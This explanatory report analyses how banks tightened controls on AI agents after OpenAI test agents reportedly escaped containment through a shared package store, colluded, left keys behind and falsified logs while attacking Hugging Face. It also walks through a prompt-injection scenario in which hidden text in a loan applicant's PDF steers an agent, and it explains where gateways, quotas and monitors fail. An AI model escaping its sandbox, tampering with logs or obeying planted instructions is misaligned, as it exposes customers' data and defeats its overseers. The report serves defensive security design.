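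The escapes most likely sped up work that banks had already started and extended it to some new areas, such as tamper-proof records and leftover processes. Without the escapes, banks would probably still have been putting agents into their access programmes by late 2026, but they would have had less reason to study how a model breaks out of a test environment. It is fair to call the review teams a reaction to the escapes, but that description is too strong for the controls as a whole.

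### The chilling effect

The claim that Hugging Face made banks warier of the newest models has the weakest support of any in the story. It comes from one source, and the story gives no indication of how many banks grew warier or for how long. Tribuna nonetheless repeated it as fact.

The claim is also vague, since it could mean that banks delayed replacing an older model inside an existing agent or that they launched fewer agents. If they launched fewer agents, the slowdown started too early for the escapes to have caused it, because the share of agents among banks' newly announced AI uses had already dropped in the second quarter, before OpenAI disclosed anything. Those figures are worldwide and do not rule out a further drop among US banks after July.

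Banks had other reasons to hesitate over a new model. *Anthropic curbs and cost fears spur banks to shop around for AI*, from the trade publication Risk.net, reported that banks were growing wary of relying on US models because of rising costs and political uncertainty. Temporary US restrictions on Anthropic's most powerful models had applied to users outside the country, so they would worry a bank in Frankfurt more than one in Charlotte, but costs affect both. The research and advisory firm Gartner warned that if the US government ordered a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic to take a model offline, agents built around it would stop working at once, which is a good reason to have backup plans even if no agent escapes again.

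But banks also have to patch software flaws faster and faster, as Tribuna noted in connection with a recent software failure at JPMorgan, and refusing the most capable models could make that harder. Adoption may plausibly have slowed for a few weeks while the review teams did their work, but the only evidence for a longer slowdown is one anonymous remark.

### Too much caution or too little

Hardly anyone seems to have argued in public that banks are overreacting with their internal agents. The closest published views are about the drawbacks of controls in general. Deloitte warned that putting a human at every step of an agent's work could cancel out the efficiency gains, though it also advised banks to treat agents as active operators and design controls to match. Mousavizadeh and Ayles argued in March that banks will have to stick to limited uses until they learn to manage the risks of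 agents, which supports better controls at least as much as fewer controls. In TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue*, a columnist hoped that banks would "stop short of a full ban", but was writing about customers' agents.

One could easily argue that banks overreacted, because OpenAI's test conditions bore little resemblance to a bank's use of a commercial agent. A bank that set the same time limits for an agent that summarises meetings as for one that edits payment records would be restricting the first more than necessary. It is not known whether any bank has done so.

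The opposite view has more advocates, and they are on the record. In December 2025 the ABA Banking Journal (2025), the magazine of the American Bankers Association, published a warning that agents might collude or develop strategies their designers never intended. It said finance could face its own "737 Max moment" if boards and regulators didn't act, a reference to the Boeing airliner that regulators grounded after two crashes involving an automated control system. Seven months later, hundreds of OpenAI's agents colluded. The Wolters Kluwer study that Crosman covered in June found that 72% of banks lacked kill switches for their AI models. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance products and the survey predates the escapes, but even if the current figure is much lower, many banks probably still lack a kill switch.

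Other critics have faulted regulators. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, reported that in September state attorneys general urged Congress to act, after federal banking agencies had left agentic AI out of their guidance all year. In October, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee called on regulators to scrap new policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. The OCC's November framework addresses part of the attorneys general's complaint, but it gives examiners points to consider and sets few firm requirements.

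JPMorgan Chase has provided some of the most useful evidence that the work is unfinished, because it spoke on the record. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, the bank said many practices for governing agents were "nascent" and not yet uniform across the industry. It added that a firm using someone else's agent may depend on the supplier for the information it needs to oversee that agent. Although a review team can change an agent's login permissions in an afternoon, it cannot inspect how OpenAI or Anthropic trained the underlying model.

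## Guarding against outside agents and guarding against the bank's own

While some banks were studying how OpenAI's agents got out, several of the biggest were also dealing with a more visible problem in their customers' AI assistants. Meta launched one, Muse, in September 2026. A customer can give such an assistant a bank username and password and ask it to pay a bill or look for a better savings rate. The assistant then acts as a third-party agent, meaning one the bank doesn't run, and the bank may struggle to tell it from the customer.

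### The October blocks

On an earnings call on 13 October, JPMorgan Chase's Jamie Dimon said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to customer accounts or acting on them, as Hong reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* (2026). Three other firms described similar policies the same week. Charles Schwab, a brokerage with $13.3 trillion of client assets, was stopping unauthorised agents from logging in for clients. Its chief executive, Rick Wurster, said the firm was worried about agents using a client's credentials inside Schwab's systems and outside its control, not about AI itself, according to 财联社's *华尔街机构纷纷对外部AI智能体设限* (2026). PYMNTS reported that Schwab was blocking Muse dozens of times a week.

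Citi said it did not let third-party agents log in to customer accounts or make transactions on its digital platforms. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Bank of America described its limits as temporary while it works out who is liable for payments that AI authorises. The bank also wants a human to approve money leaving an account.

On 22 October, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that major banks had detected unauthorised agents inside customer accounts, usually because the customer had handed over the login. Some of these agents had contacted call centres or seemed to do things the customer had not asked for. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking outside agents too, and Wells Fargo was among the banks "racing to contain" the risks.

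The evidence that agents exceeded their instructions is thin. Axios gave no numbers, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". Reuters could not immediately verify the detections, according to EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026). The banks may not know either, since Axios' sources said many can't tell whether a customer directed an agent's actions. If a customer tells an agent "get me a better rate" and it tries to move the savings, the bank sees only the attempted transfer.

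The blocks also left gaps. Most banks allow read-only access or are moving towards it, so an approved service can show an agent the customer's balance but can't let it move money. Budgeting apps such as Quicken have had this kind of access for years. An agent that types in a real password and behaves enough like a person may also get past the blocks, and nobody outside the banks knows how often that happens.

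### Security and deposits

Banks also had a commercial reason to keep these agents out. US checking accounts pay 0.1% on average, while some savings products pay 3.3% to 5%, and an assistant could move a household's idle cash automatically. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo together hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that earn no interest. Paying 3% on that money would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half their combined annual earnings, according to figures Albu reported alongside a warning from the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo. Wells Fargo's chief executive, Charlie Scharf, called the worry greatly exaggerated, since customers can already move their money online in minutes.

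The two motives are hard to separate by looking at what banks blocked, because letting an agent read a balance poses little threat to security or deposits, while letting it transfer money threatens both. JPMorgan and Schwab were also developing their own AI or cash-management tools for customers, so they stood to gain from keeping competitors out. Still, a bank could care about its deposits and also be right about the security risk. Regulators privately welcomed the restrictions, according to Albu.

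Banks kept guarding against outside agents after they turned to their own. When Reuters reported in November that banks were tightening internal controls, it described the blocks on outside agents as already under way. Axios reported that some banks were also planning how to secure accounts and restore customers' access the day after a serious incident. On 7 December, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators were examining whether banks' policies on liability for agents were unfair.

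### Two threat models

A threat model is a statement of who or what might cause harm, by what route, and to which systems. The two kinds of agent need different ones:

| | Third-party agent | Internal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | A customer, through a technology company's assistant | The bank, whoever made the underlying model |
| Whose credentials it holds | Usually the customer's | Its own, or an employee's |
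| Where it starts | At the bank's website, app or call centre | Inside the bank's systems |
| What it can reach | The accounts of the customer who authorised it | Whatever its permissions cover, which may include every customer's records |
| Which defence applies | Spotting and refusing automated logins, or offering a restricted connection | Limits on access and running time, monitoring, and a way to stop it |
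| Who bears the loss | Unsettled | Usually the bank first, though it may try to recover money from a supplier |

An internal agent can do more damage. A customer's faulty assistant can empty that customer's account, and many assistants with the same fault could empty many accounts, but each needs its own customer's login. One internal agent with broad permissions could alter thousands of records in a night. The bank also can't use its simplest defence, which is to block the agent. It can block Muse and carry on as usual, but if it locks out its own loan agent, the loan files pile up.

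A bank has far more control over an internal agent than over a customer's AI assistant. It can choose the internal agent's model, set its permissions and record its every action. With a customer's assistant, the bank sees only what arrives at the login page.

Who bears the losses is least clear when a third-party agent is involved. Dimon said that customers who authorise an outside agent must answer for that decision, according to 财联社. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Jamie Dimon warns AI agents accessing bank accounts shift liability to customers* (2026) reported a softer version, that responsibility "could shift". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress in September that developers should be accountable for their products and that AI labs should get no immunity. No federal law fully divides responsibility among the developer, the company deploying the agent and the user. FinRegLab's *The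 Next Wave Arrives* (2025) called for clearer rules on errors and disputes a year before the blocks.

The two columns overlap in places. An internal agent using an employee's login raises much the same problem as Muse using a customer's, because a valid login no longer shows who is acting. The remedies are also starting to look alike. Schwab plans to give outside models a controlled connection that lets them read balances and research but not transfer money. Andrew Shikiar, who heads the FIDO Alliance, which sets login standards, told Daly that banks are right to limit agents until agents have verifiable credentials. He wants an agent to be able to prove who authorised it and for what. A bank would want similar proof from an agent on its own payroll system.

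### The argument for treating an agent as an insider

The case for treating internal agents as an insider risk has three premises:

1. The agent already holds legitimate access to the bank's systems.
2. It may act outside its task even if no attacker is involved.
3. Defences at the bank's perimeter, which exist to keep strangers out, won't stop it.

If all three hold, the bank has to limit and watch the agent from the inside, much as it does with trusted staff.

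The first premise is true almost by definition, since an agent without access can't do any work, but it is also true of much ordinary software. Banks have long run programs that log in to databases overnight and change thousands of records, and few people would compare those programs to a dishonest teller.

The second premise therefore distinguishes agents from ordinary programs. An agent that finds a folder locked might look for another route, which an ordinary program won't do even if it has a bug. OpenAI's agents repeatedly looked for other routes when blocked, and Galletti warned of similar behavior at banks. Nobody has published a case of this at a bank, so the premise rests on incidents elsewhere. But a bank with agents that can reach payment systems would want protection even if only a tiny share of runs went wrong.

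The third premise is mostly right. A firewall would not stop the loan agent from opening the wrong loan file, because opening loan files is the agent's job. Perimeter controls could still stop an agent that tries to leave the bank's network, for instance by blocking connections to unfamiliar websites. OpenAI had a similar barrier, but its agents got around it through the package store.

Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, made the best-known version of this argument in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, posted on his personal site on 10 October 2026. He notes that engineers can trace what conventional software does to a particular piece of code, but nobody can do this for a large AI model. Yet companies are giving these models sensitive data and letting them take important actions. He argues that a company remains responsible for what a model does, whatever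 its supplier's assurances, so it must keep "the supply of intelligence" separate from "the authority over it".

This means putting the controls outside the model. Nadella traces the idea to a security principle from the 1970s, under which a program must not be able to bypass or tamper with whatever enforces its permissions. He adds that no model should be the only check on its own work, every meaningful action should leave tamper-proof evidence that a person can read, and an authorised person should always be able to stop a model mid-task. He wants companies to be able to read a model's written reasoning, but doesn't think they can depend on it, because it may not faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer.

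Nadella argues that models, like any capable actor with access to important systems, can make mistakes or be compromised. He doesn't claim that they are malicious. He borrows the controls that companies use on insiders, but he says companies should assume from the start that a model is compromised. Banks trust their staff more than that. They check new employees, then extend some trust and watch for signs that it was misplaced.

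Nadella has a commercial interest in this argument, because Microsoft sells AI models as well as the security and identity software that customers buy to protect themselves from AI. That doesn't make the argument wrong, and its main elements are older than AI. Nothing suggests that banks got the idea from him, although *Treat your AI models as insider risk* (Neely, 2026) reports that he told a Commonwealth Bank event in Sydney in November that every agent needs its own identity, permissions and audit trail. Neely, who writes about AI and accountability, compares such an agent to a brilliant analyst, who does not get signing rights on the treasury account. How capable an agent is and how much authority it should have are separate questions, but a company can easily settle both at once by clicking "allow".

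### Malicious, negligent or compromised

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US government's civilian cyber-defence agency, defines an insider as any person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. Read literally, that excludes software. The rest of the definition fits agents better, because CISA counts harm that an insider does unwittingly as well as deliberately. Security teams commonly sort insiders into three types:

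- A malicious insider means to cause harm or to profit from it, like a clerk who sells customers' data. There is no public evidence of a bank's agent doing anything comparable of its own accord.
- A negligent insider causes harm through carelessness. An agent that misreads an instruction and overwrites a repayment history looks similar from the outside, although the carelessness may really belong to whoever gave it permission to edit the record.
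- A compromised insider is someone whose account or actions an outsider controls. This fits agents best, because prompt injection gives an outsider that control without a stolen password.

An agent that pursues its goal too hard is difficult to classify as careless, malicious or controlled by an outsider. OpenAI's agents recognised that they were out of bounds and carried on, which is worse than carelessness. But they had no grudge against Hugging Face, no use for its money and no outside attacker directing them. Crosman described agents that launch attacks unprompted as "non-malicious", which is fair but incomplete.

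Negligence is probably the nearest of CISA's categories, because it includes people who know the security rules and choose to ignore them. But CISA's typical example is holding a secure door open for a stranger, which is a brief lapse, unlike spending half a day taking over the building's control systems.

Banking's own history offers a better comparison in Wells Fargo, where employees opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for in the years before 2016. They did so largely because managers pressed them to meet the bank's sales targets, and many were trying to keep their jobs. Restricting their computer access might have reduced the damage, but it would not have removed the targets. Similarly, a bank that tells its loan agent to clear every file by morning, and measures it on nothing else, gives it a reason to cut corners. The insider team would then need to review the agent's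 instructions as well as its permissions, but insider programmes don't normally review the goals that the business sets for its staff.

### Which insider practices carry over

Some of the standard practices for managing insiders work better on software than on people, while others need a good deal of adapting.

- Vetting carries over as testing. A bank can run an agent through thousands of trial cases before giving it any access, which it could never do with a job applicant. But the result goes out of date quickly. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, told Daly that firms should reassess their controls after a model update, a new tool, a changed prompt or a broader mandate. He also said auditors need to test the agent's whole path through a task, including unexpected paths.
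- Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires, carries over almost unchanged. It may even be easier to apply, because nobody has to worry about offending an agent by taking away its access to a folder.
- Dual control requires a second person to approve a sensitive action, such as a large payment. It works for agents if such actions are rare, since approving every step would bring the loss of efficiency that Deloitte warned about. A second agent built on the same model is a poor substitute for the human, because it might simply repeat the first one's mistake.
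- Activity logs carry over if the agent can't falsify them, as some of OpenAI's agents did.
- Mandatory leave is an old bank practice, often two consecutive weeks a year, which exposes frauds that need someone's daily attention. A bank could pause an agent and have people or a different model do its work for a while. Putting in another copy of the same agent would prove little, because the copy might hide the same problem.
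- Withdrawing access on departure sounds simple, since a bank can cancel an agent's login in seconds. But the agent may have created other accounts or saved keys elsewhere, as OpenAI's did. It may also be halfway through a batch of payments. Cutting it off without a fallback is "its own operational incident", as an expert told Crosman in June.

A bank could adopt every item on the list without believing that its agents resemble people or using the word "insider". Least privilege and logging were computer-security rules long before anyone proposed applying them to AI. Calling agents insiders may be useful mainly because it makes clear that the insider-risk team is partly responsible for them, at a time when the cybersecurity and model-risk teams might each assume that the other is watching.

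### Where the comparison breaks down

Banks designed their insider programmes around individuals. A programme might closely monitor one trader whose behaviour has changed, but a bank can start 500 copies of an agent in an afternoon. If the agent has too much access, so do all 500 copies. The copies may also work together, whereas a human conspirator has to recruit colleagues and risk being reported by one of them. *Banks batten down the hatches for rogue AI agent swarms* (Crosman, 2026) presented agents as increasingly collaborative, creative and fast, and OpenAI's agents needed only a few days to organise the Hugging Face attack.

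The speed of AI agents makes this worse. Human insiders often leave clues over several weeks, such as unusual downloads or a string of small transfers, which gives investigators time to build a case. OpenAI's agents spread through Hugging Face's servers in about half a day. Monitoring software can act quickly enough to suspend an agent automatically, but this helps only if the bank can define suspicious behaviour well enough to avoid stopping the agent every hour.

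Banks also can't deter an agent with the threat of punishment, because it has no career or savings to lose. Most bank employees who are tempted to steal know that they could lose their jobs or go to prison, and that probably prevents more theft than cameras do. A bank usually can't train bad behaviour out of an agent either. The agent's developer can try, but OpenAI's experience suggests that developers do not always succeed. The bank can still hold people accountable for the agent. BNY gives its digital employees human managers, so someone can answer for an agent's mistakes, although a manager responsible for a dozen fast-moving agents may not be able to prevent many of those mistakes.

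Agents also share weaknesses in a way that employees don't. If one loan officer is fooled by a forged tax return, another might still notice the odd typeface, but two agents built on the same model with the same instructions are likely to fall for the same trick. A fraudster who finds a hidden instruction that works can use it on every application, and perhaps at every bank that uses the model. Nadella's answer is to use different models, so that no single one becomes indispensable or checks its own work. This is sensible but expensive, and different models may still share some blind spots. When a bank does find a shared flaw, it can fix every copy at once.

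Agents are much easier to control than people in several ways. A bank can record everything an agent does without invading its privacy, rerun it on yesterday's work to see whether it behaves the same way, and replace it without a legal dispute. It can also deny an agent internet access for as long as it runs. Calling agents insiders or digital employees is risky because managers may give them the benefit of the doubt, as they would a colleague.

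### From the lab to the bank

The strongest objection to the banks' reaction is that the evidence behind it comes from tests unlike a bank's ordinary use of AI. Reuters called the escaped OpenAI models "experimental", and OpenAI was testing their hacking skills with the usual filters off. A bank that buys a commercial model to summarise loan files is not running such a test, and OpenAI's own repeat tests suggest that its models are far less likely to launch attacks in their commercial form.

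That is a good reason not to estimate the danger at a bank from what happened at OpenAI, but a weaker reason to dismiss the danger, because the trouble at OpenAI did not begin with hacking. The first agent that tried to get out was looking for files for a spreadsheet task, which is much closer to what banks' agents do than ExploitGym is. The agent was still in training, and a finished product would probably have behaved better, but an agent at a bank will run into missing files and locked folders all the time. Anthropic's October report also covered unintended actions during the company's internal use of Claude, in addition to those during tests.

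Three conditions seem to carry over from the lab: the agent can't finish its task by the permitted route, it has enough time to look for another, and it has access to a system that offers one. Banks can judge their own agents by these conditions. A coding agent that runs for two hours and can download outside software meets most of them. A note-taking agent that can read one call transcript and write to one customer's record meets hardly any, and treating it as a potential criminal would waste the security team's time.

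## Limiting what an agent can reach and how long it can work

A bank can limit what an agent can reach when it gets stuck and how long it can spend looking for a workaround. Most of the controls that Reuters reported in November do one or the other, but the banks have published little about how they build them. JPMorganChase's *Response to Consultation*, a July 2026 letter to the Financial Stability Board (FSB), gives the most detailed public account, though the bank was still building the framework it describes. Security researchers have described the usual designs more fully.

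### An identity and an owner

A bank gives an agent its own identity by creating a record and an account for it, so that the agent's requests carry its own name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) says the record should include an owner, a business purpose, the model, the tools the agent may use and the actions that need a person's approval.

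A loan agent's work may appear in the log as a loan officer's if the agent doesn't have its own name. If the agent shares an account with ten other programs, the bank can't cut it off without stopping them too. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) argues that an agent should not impersonate a user or an ordinary program.

The owner is the person who answers for the agent and decides whether it still needs its access. *AI Identity* (2026) cites a specialist group that wants organisations to record an owner for every non-human identity they issue. The FSB's non-binding consultation suggested adapting human-resources controls to treat agents as "synthetic employees", according to TechInformed's *FSB calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*. JPMorganChase, the largest US bank, objected to the comparison with staff and replied that firms should concentrate on tracing actions and holding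 people accountable. It still wants identifiable human owners and favours many of the same controls.

Its letter also says an agent may act in its own right, on behalf of a person, or as a privileged part of the system. A loan agent acting for one officer should see only that officer's files, while one acting for the whole department needs its own limits.

A register doesn't cover what Surapani and colleagues call "shadow agents", which are assistants and scripts that run outside it, often on a shared key or on access that an employee has passed along. Frontier Enterprise's *Do AI agents in banking need a kill switch?*, an opinion piece about South-East Asia, says such agents are common in large banks but gives no figures. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy governance drives people to create agents in secret, so registering an agent has to be easier than avoiding registration.

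### Narrow credentials that expire

A bank can use an agent's identity to check who is making a request, but the agent also needs permission for what it requests. The simplest credential is a fixed key, which works for anyone who holds it, so the system receiving it can't distinguish the loan agent from a thief with a copy.

Security specialists call the alternative just-in-time access. The access system uses the agent's identity, its task and the record it needs to issue a token for that purpose alone. The token might let the agent read one applicant's file for 15 minutes, after which the token is useless to anyone who finds it. Short expiry times would have made the keys that OpenAI's agents left behind less useful.

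The same rule should apply when one agent hands work to another. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) says the second agent should receive only the permissions its part of the job requires, which can be as narrow as read-only access to particular rows of a table. According to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*, the FSB also recommended least privilege for sub-agents and permissions that change in real time.

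Existing access software makes this difficult because its permissions describe software functions, not tasks. A permission to send email doesn't specify the recipient or the contents. Surapani and colleagues examined Amazon's Bedrock Agents, a commercial platform for running agents, and found that every call passes through an access check. But when one agent calls another, the second works under the permissions attached to a role rather than a narrower set for the specific task. The credential also doesn't identify the person the agents are working for. A bank that adds agents to its existing identity programme will therefore have each request checked, but the check may not cover whether an agent needs a particular record for the loan it is processing.

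Expiry has its own weakness. Tokens last for a fixed time, so one may outlast the loan decision it was issued for or run out halfway through it. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, add that a sub-agent can keep working after the agent above it has changed the plan, and that a queued message can go out after someone has withdrawn approval for it. Automatic renewal can also defeat the purpose of expiry. If the system issues a new token whenever the agent requests one, a misbehaving agent can keep its access indefinitely, even though someone who steals a token loses access after 15 minutes.

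### Passwords the agent cannot read

An agent can't leak a password it never receives. In some of the designs Zhou and Zhang survey, an intermediary holds the credentials. The agent sends the intermediary a description of the operation it is requesting. The intermediary compares the description with what the user approved, performs the operation itself and returns the result.

This would have stopped agents from sharing credentials on a message board, one of the habits that made the July attack so effective. It also protects against hidden instructions to reveal an agent's login. But an agent can still misuse a password it doesn't know by asking the intermediary to do something harmful. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its legitimate authority for someone who has none because it can't identify whose request it is carrying out.

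Storing passwords and keys securely helps little if an agent can find copies elsewhere. Programmers sometimes leave keys in source code, and coding agents read a lot of it. The intermediary is also a risk because it holds the keys to every system behind it, so a bank would have to protect it better than OpenAI protected its package store.

### One request, from the agent to the record

Surapani and colleagues illustrate such a system with a calendar assistant. A user asks it to summarize the week's meetings, and one invitation contains an instruction to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The access system lets the assistant read the calendar but blocks both the salary lookup and the email.

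An invented version for a loan agent could run as follows:

1. A loan officer asks the agent to prepare a decision on one application. The bank's software creates a grant that lets the agent read that applicant's documents and repayment history and write one draft within 30 minutes.
2. The agent opens the applicant's tax return. Hidden text in the PDF tells it to fetch another customer's history as well.
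3. The model asks for the applicant's repayment history. The request goes to a gateway in front of the customer database.
4. The gateway confirms which agent is asking and for which officer. It checks that the grant is still valid, that the customer matches the application, that the agent only wants to read and that it hasn't used up its quota. Everything matches, so the gateway fetches the history with a credential that it keeps to itself.
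5. The model asks for the other customer's history. The agent, the officer and the type of request are the same, but the grant doesn't cover this customer. The gateway refuses.
6. The gateway records both decisions. The officer sees the refusal and can let it stand or approve the request once.

The gateway can refuse a request without detecting that the hidden text is an attack. It would also refuse if the model had decided by itself that the other customer looked relevant. This is a big advantage over a filter that searches documents for suspicious wording, because attackers can keep rewording. But the gateway can't stop hidden text from getting the agent to do something the grant allows. For example, an instruction to recommend approval would pass every check in the list.

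The result also depends on where the bank puts the check. A check close to the model can use information about the task, but an agent may be able to bypass it by reaching the database another way. The database can check every request that arrives, but it often receives only a valid login and a customer number. If the loan agent's account could read every customer's file, a check at the database alone would have allowed the request in step 5. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks in several places because no single check both has information about the whole task and controls the final action.

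### Separating agents from critical and live systems

Network separation blocks connections between systems, whatever an account's permissions allow. Equipment between two parts of the bank's network checks the source and destination of each connection and drops any that isn't on an approved list. An agent with no route to the payment system can't reach it, even with a stolen administrator password. This separation is meant to prevent rapid spread like that seen at Hugging Face.

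Attempts to separate an agent from other systems tend to fail through resources that both sides need. OpenAI's agents got out through a shared package store, and a bank has many similar shared resources. For example, a bank's loan agent might have no connection to the payment system but be able to change an application's status to "approved". If the payment system pays out on every approved loan, the agent can move money without connecting to it. To find such routes, a bank has to trace what happens to an agent's output, which is harder than reviewing a list of network connections.

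A test environment needs the same separation, applied more strictly. It should contain copies of the bank's software, made-up customers and credentials that don't work anywhere else, so that an agent that goes wrong there can't change a real balance. The separation fails if someone copies in real customer records to make the test more realistic, or leaves a live password in a settings file. Isolation also makes testing less informative. A simulated database may never time out or lock a folder, so the agent may first encounter those problems on the live system. Naresh Raheja, the former regulator quoted in The News International, said agents can show behaviours after deployment that testing and validation didn't identify. A bank can reduce this problem by giving a new agent read-only access to live systems before letting it make changes.

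### Limits on time and work

All the controls so far depend on someone having drawn the boundaries correctly. Limits on running time and on the amount of work restrict how much harm an agent can do if those boundaries are wrong. A time limit needs only a clock, but to limit work the bank must count something it cares about, such as records opened, payments prepared or money spent on computing. According to The News International, banks limit agents' work to reduce the cost and the damage if an agent goes wrong.

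An invented example shows how the limits interact. A loan-file agent touches *r* records a minute and has a session limit of *L* minutes. It goes wrong at the very start of a session, and the bank stops it *D* minutes later. It also has a quota of *Q* records. The largest number of records it can expose is

*exposure = the smaller of Q and r × min(L, D)*

where min(*L*, *D*) means whichever of the two times is shorter. If the agent touches 200 records a minute, the results are:

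| Limits in place | Calculation | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour session, no detection, no quota | 200 × 1,440 | 288,000 |
| 30-minute session, no detection, no quota | 200 × 30 | 6,000 |
| 30-minute session, stopped after 10 minutes, no quota | 200 × 10 | 2,000 |
| 30-minute session, stopped after 10 minutes, quota of 500 | Quota reached after 2.5 minutes | 500 |

Shortening the session cuts the exposure by 98%, even if nobody notices a problem. A monitoring team that needs 45 minutes to react adds nothing to a 30-minute limit, because the session ends first. A tight quota makes the biggest difference here, but only because a loan decision needs few records. An agent that searches for money laundering might legitimately need thousands, so a bank has to set a quota for each task.

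The formula leaves out several things, most of which make the true exposure larger. If the bank's scheduler starts a new session whenever the old one ends, the agent gets 48 half-hour sessions a day, and if all of them go wrong, the total is back to 288,000 records. A quota prevents this only if it carries over from one session to the next. Agents can also work side by side. Twenty copies with 30-minute limits could expose up to 120,000 records, or fewer if they open some of the same files. A limit on each agent also does little to limit the group if agents continue each other's work, as OpenAI's agents did with the notes and code they left for one another.

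The rate of 200 records a minute is a simplification too. One database query can return 10,000 rows, so a quota that counts queries may miss the largest leaks. The formula also treats every record alike, even though changing ten payment instructions could do more harm than reading 6,000 addresses.

A quota also doesn't account for what an agent can infer by combining records. US supervisors have asked banks whether AI tools can "access or infer data beyond authorized limits", The Daily Record reported in June. Surapani and colleagues rated ten kinds of security mechanism on whether they limit the total information an agent gathers to what its task requires, and none scored higher than "partial". A quota is a crude substitute for such a limit because a few permitted records may reveal something the agent shouldn't know.

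### JPMorganChase's rule

JPMorganChase's *Securing the next generation of AI agents* (2026), published four months before the Hugging Face attack, bases the strictness of an agent's controls on what the agent can access and do. Confined agents that can only read get lighter guardrails. The strictest controls go to agents with all three parts of what security specialists call the "lethal trifecta": they process untrusted inputs, have access to sensitive data and can act externally. For those agents, the bank wants controls that operate continuously while the agent is running, as well as when the bank builds it.

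The combination matters because each part supplies something an attacker needs. Suppose a loan agent reads applicants' PDFs, can look up any customer and can send email. An applicant hides an instruction in a tax return, and the agent looks up other customers and emails their details to the applicant. If the agent never reads outside documents, the applicant can't give it instructions. If it can't look up other customers, there is little to steal. If it can't send anything out, the details stay inside the bank, perhaps in the wrong loan file, where staff can delete them. An agent with only two of these abilities can still cause trouble.

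Removing one ability may therefore take less work than guarding all three. The loan agent could draft its email and leave an officer to send it. This takes the officer a few seconds and moves the agent out of the highest-risk group, provided the officer reads the draft.

Splitting the abilities among several agents is less reliable. If one agent reads the PDFs and passes summaries to another that has customer records and email, the summaries may include the hidden instruction. JPMorganChase warns that individually authorised actions can still produce unintended results in combination. A bank would do better to apply the rule to the whole chain of agents than to each one separately.

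The rule is weaker against agents that go wrong without an attacker. OpenAI's agents, for example, went wrong without anyone feeding them a poisoned document. An agent that updates repayment histories using only the bank's own data doesn't meet all three conditions, but it could still corrupt thousands of records overnight. The bank's July letter also takes into account an agent's autonomy and whether its actions can be reversed. By that standard, the repayment agent would need strict limits too.

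Some evidence suggests that banks can get useful work out of agents in the lighter category. American Banker's *How banks can safely use AI in the cyber operations center* covered a presentation by Gupta and Mittal, who said that security teams worked faster when AI summarised, drafted and linked evidence. They also said that having AI make decisions or act on security alerts would create new incidents. But this is a single presentation about security work, and summarising is of limited use to a bank that wants an agent to complete a loan.

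### What the limits cost

According to Surapani and colleagues, a simple permission check runs in microseconds, but one that considers the task, the chain of delegation and the source of a request may take tens to hundreds of milliseconds. The invented loan agent spends 300 milliseconds on each record, so adding a 100-millisecond check to each one would slow it from 200 records a minute to 150. A bank could use a quicker check for harmless requests, but attackers would then try to make their requests look harmless.

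Short sessions also conflict with JPMorganChase's plans for agents that run for days, because a 30-minute limit would interrupt them many times. An agent could save its progress and continue under a new grant, but restarting this way weakens the time limit, so a person or program would have to check the saved work before the next session began.

The burden on staff may be larger, because wrongly refused requests add to the human review that Deloitte warned about. If the loan agent makes 200 requests a minute and the gateway wrongly refuses 1% of them, an officer gets two appeals a minute, or 60 in a half-hour session. Few people would read them all carefully. Surapani and colleagues expect that too many prompts will lead people to approve requests mechanically and to grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. They also say that studies of these controls almost always omit the rate of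 wrongful refusals, so a bank choosing a product may not know how many appeals to expect. JPMorganChase acknowledges that human review has practical limits and suggests studying approval patterns to detect rubber-stamping.

Refusals also give people a reason to widen an agent's access. An officer with a customer waiting asks for the agent to see one more database, someone agrees, and nobody removes the permission afterwards. Access can also grow without a request, since an agent that the bank approved to read calendars may later gain email or payment tools, and an outside supplier may change what an existing tool does. Surapani and colleagues say that such changes should require fresh approval, even though the agent's own code hasn't changed.

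Requiring new approval for every small change would bring back the flood of requests. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA told Daly that he would choose which changes to review based on their level of risk. A bank could then reword an agent's greeting without a review, but would need one before connecting the agent to customer records. Banks could also let permissions expire when an agent hasn't used them for a month. That would remove forgotten access, but not an overly broad permission that the agent uses every day.

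## Detecting a misbehaving agent, shutting it down and keeping the bank running

An agent can cause trouble with a permission it legitimately uses every day, and giving the permission an expiry date won't prevent that. The bank then has to notice the trouble, stop the agent and get its work done another way. Reuters' sources said banks were working on all three but gave few details.

### Records the agent can't change

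A bank can't investigate an agent without a reliable record of what it did. The software that runs an agent usually keeps its own log. This is convenient for programmers, but an agent that can run commands on the same machine may be able to edit the log. Some of OpenAI's agents falsified their logs during the July incident. Banks are now separating activity records from agents more firmly so that agents can't alter them, according to The News International.

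The basic remedy is for a different system to write the record. When the loan agent asks for an applicant's repayment history, the gateway in front of the database can record which agent asked, for which officer, under which grant, and what it received. The gateway sends each entry to a store that accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. The agent has no login there, so taking over its own machine doesn't help it alter earlier entries.

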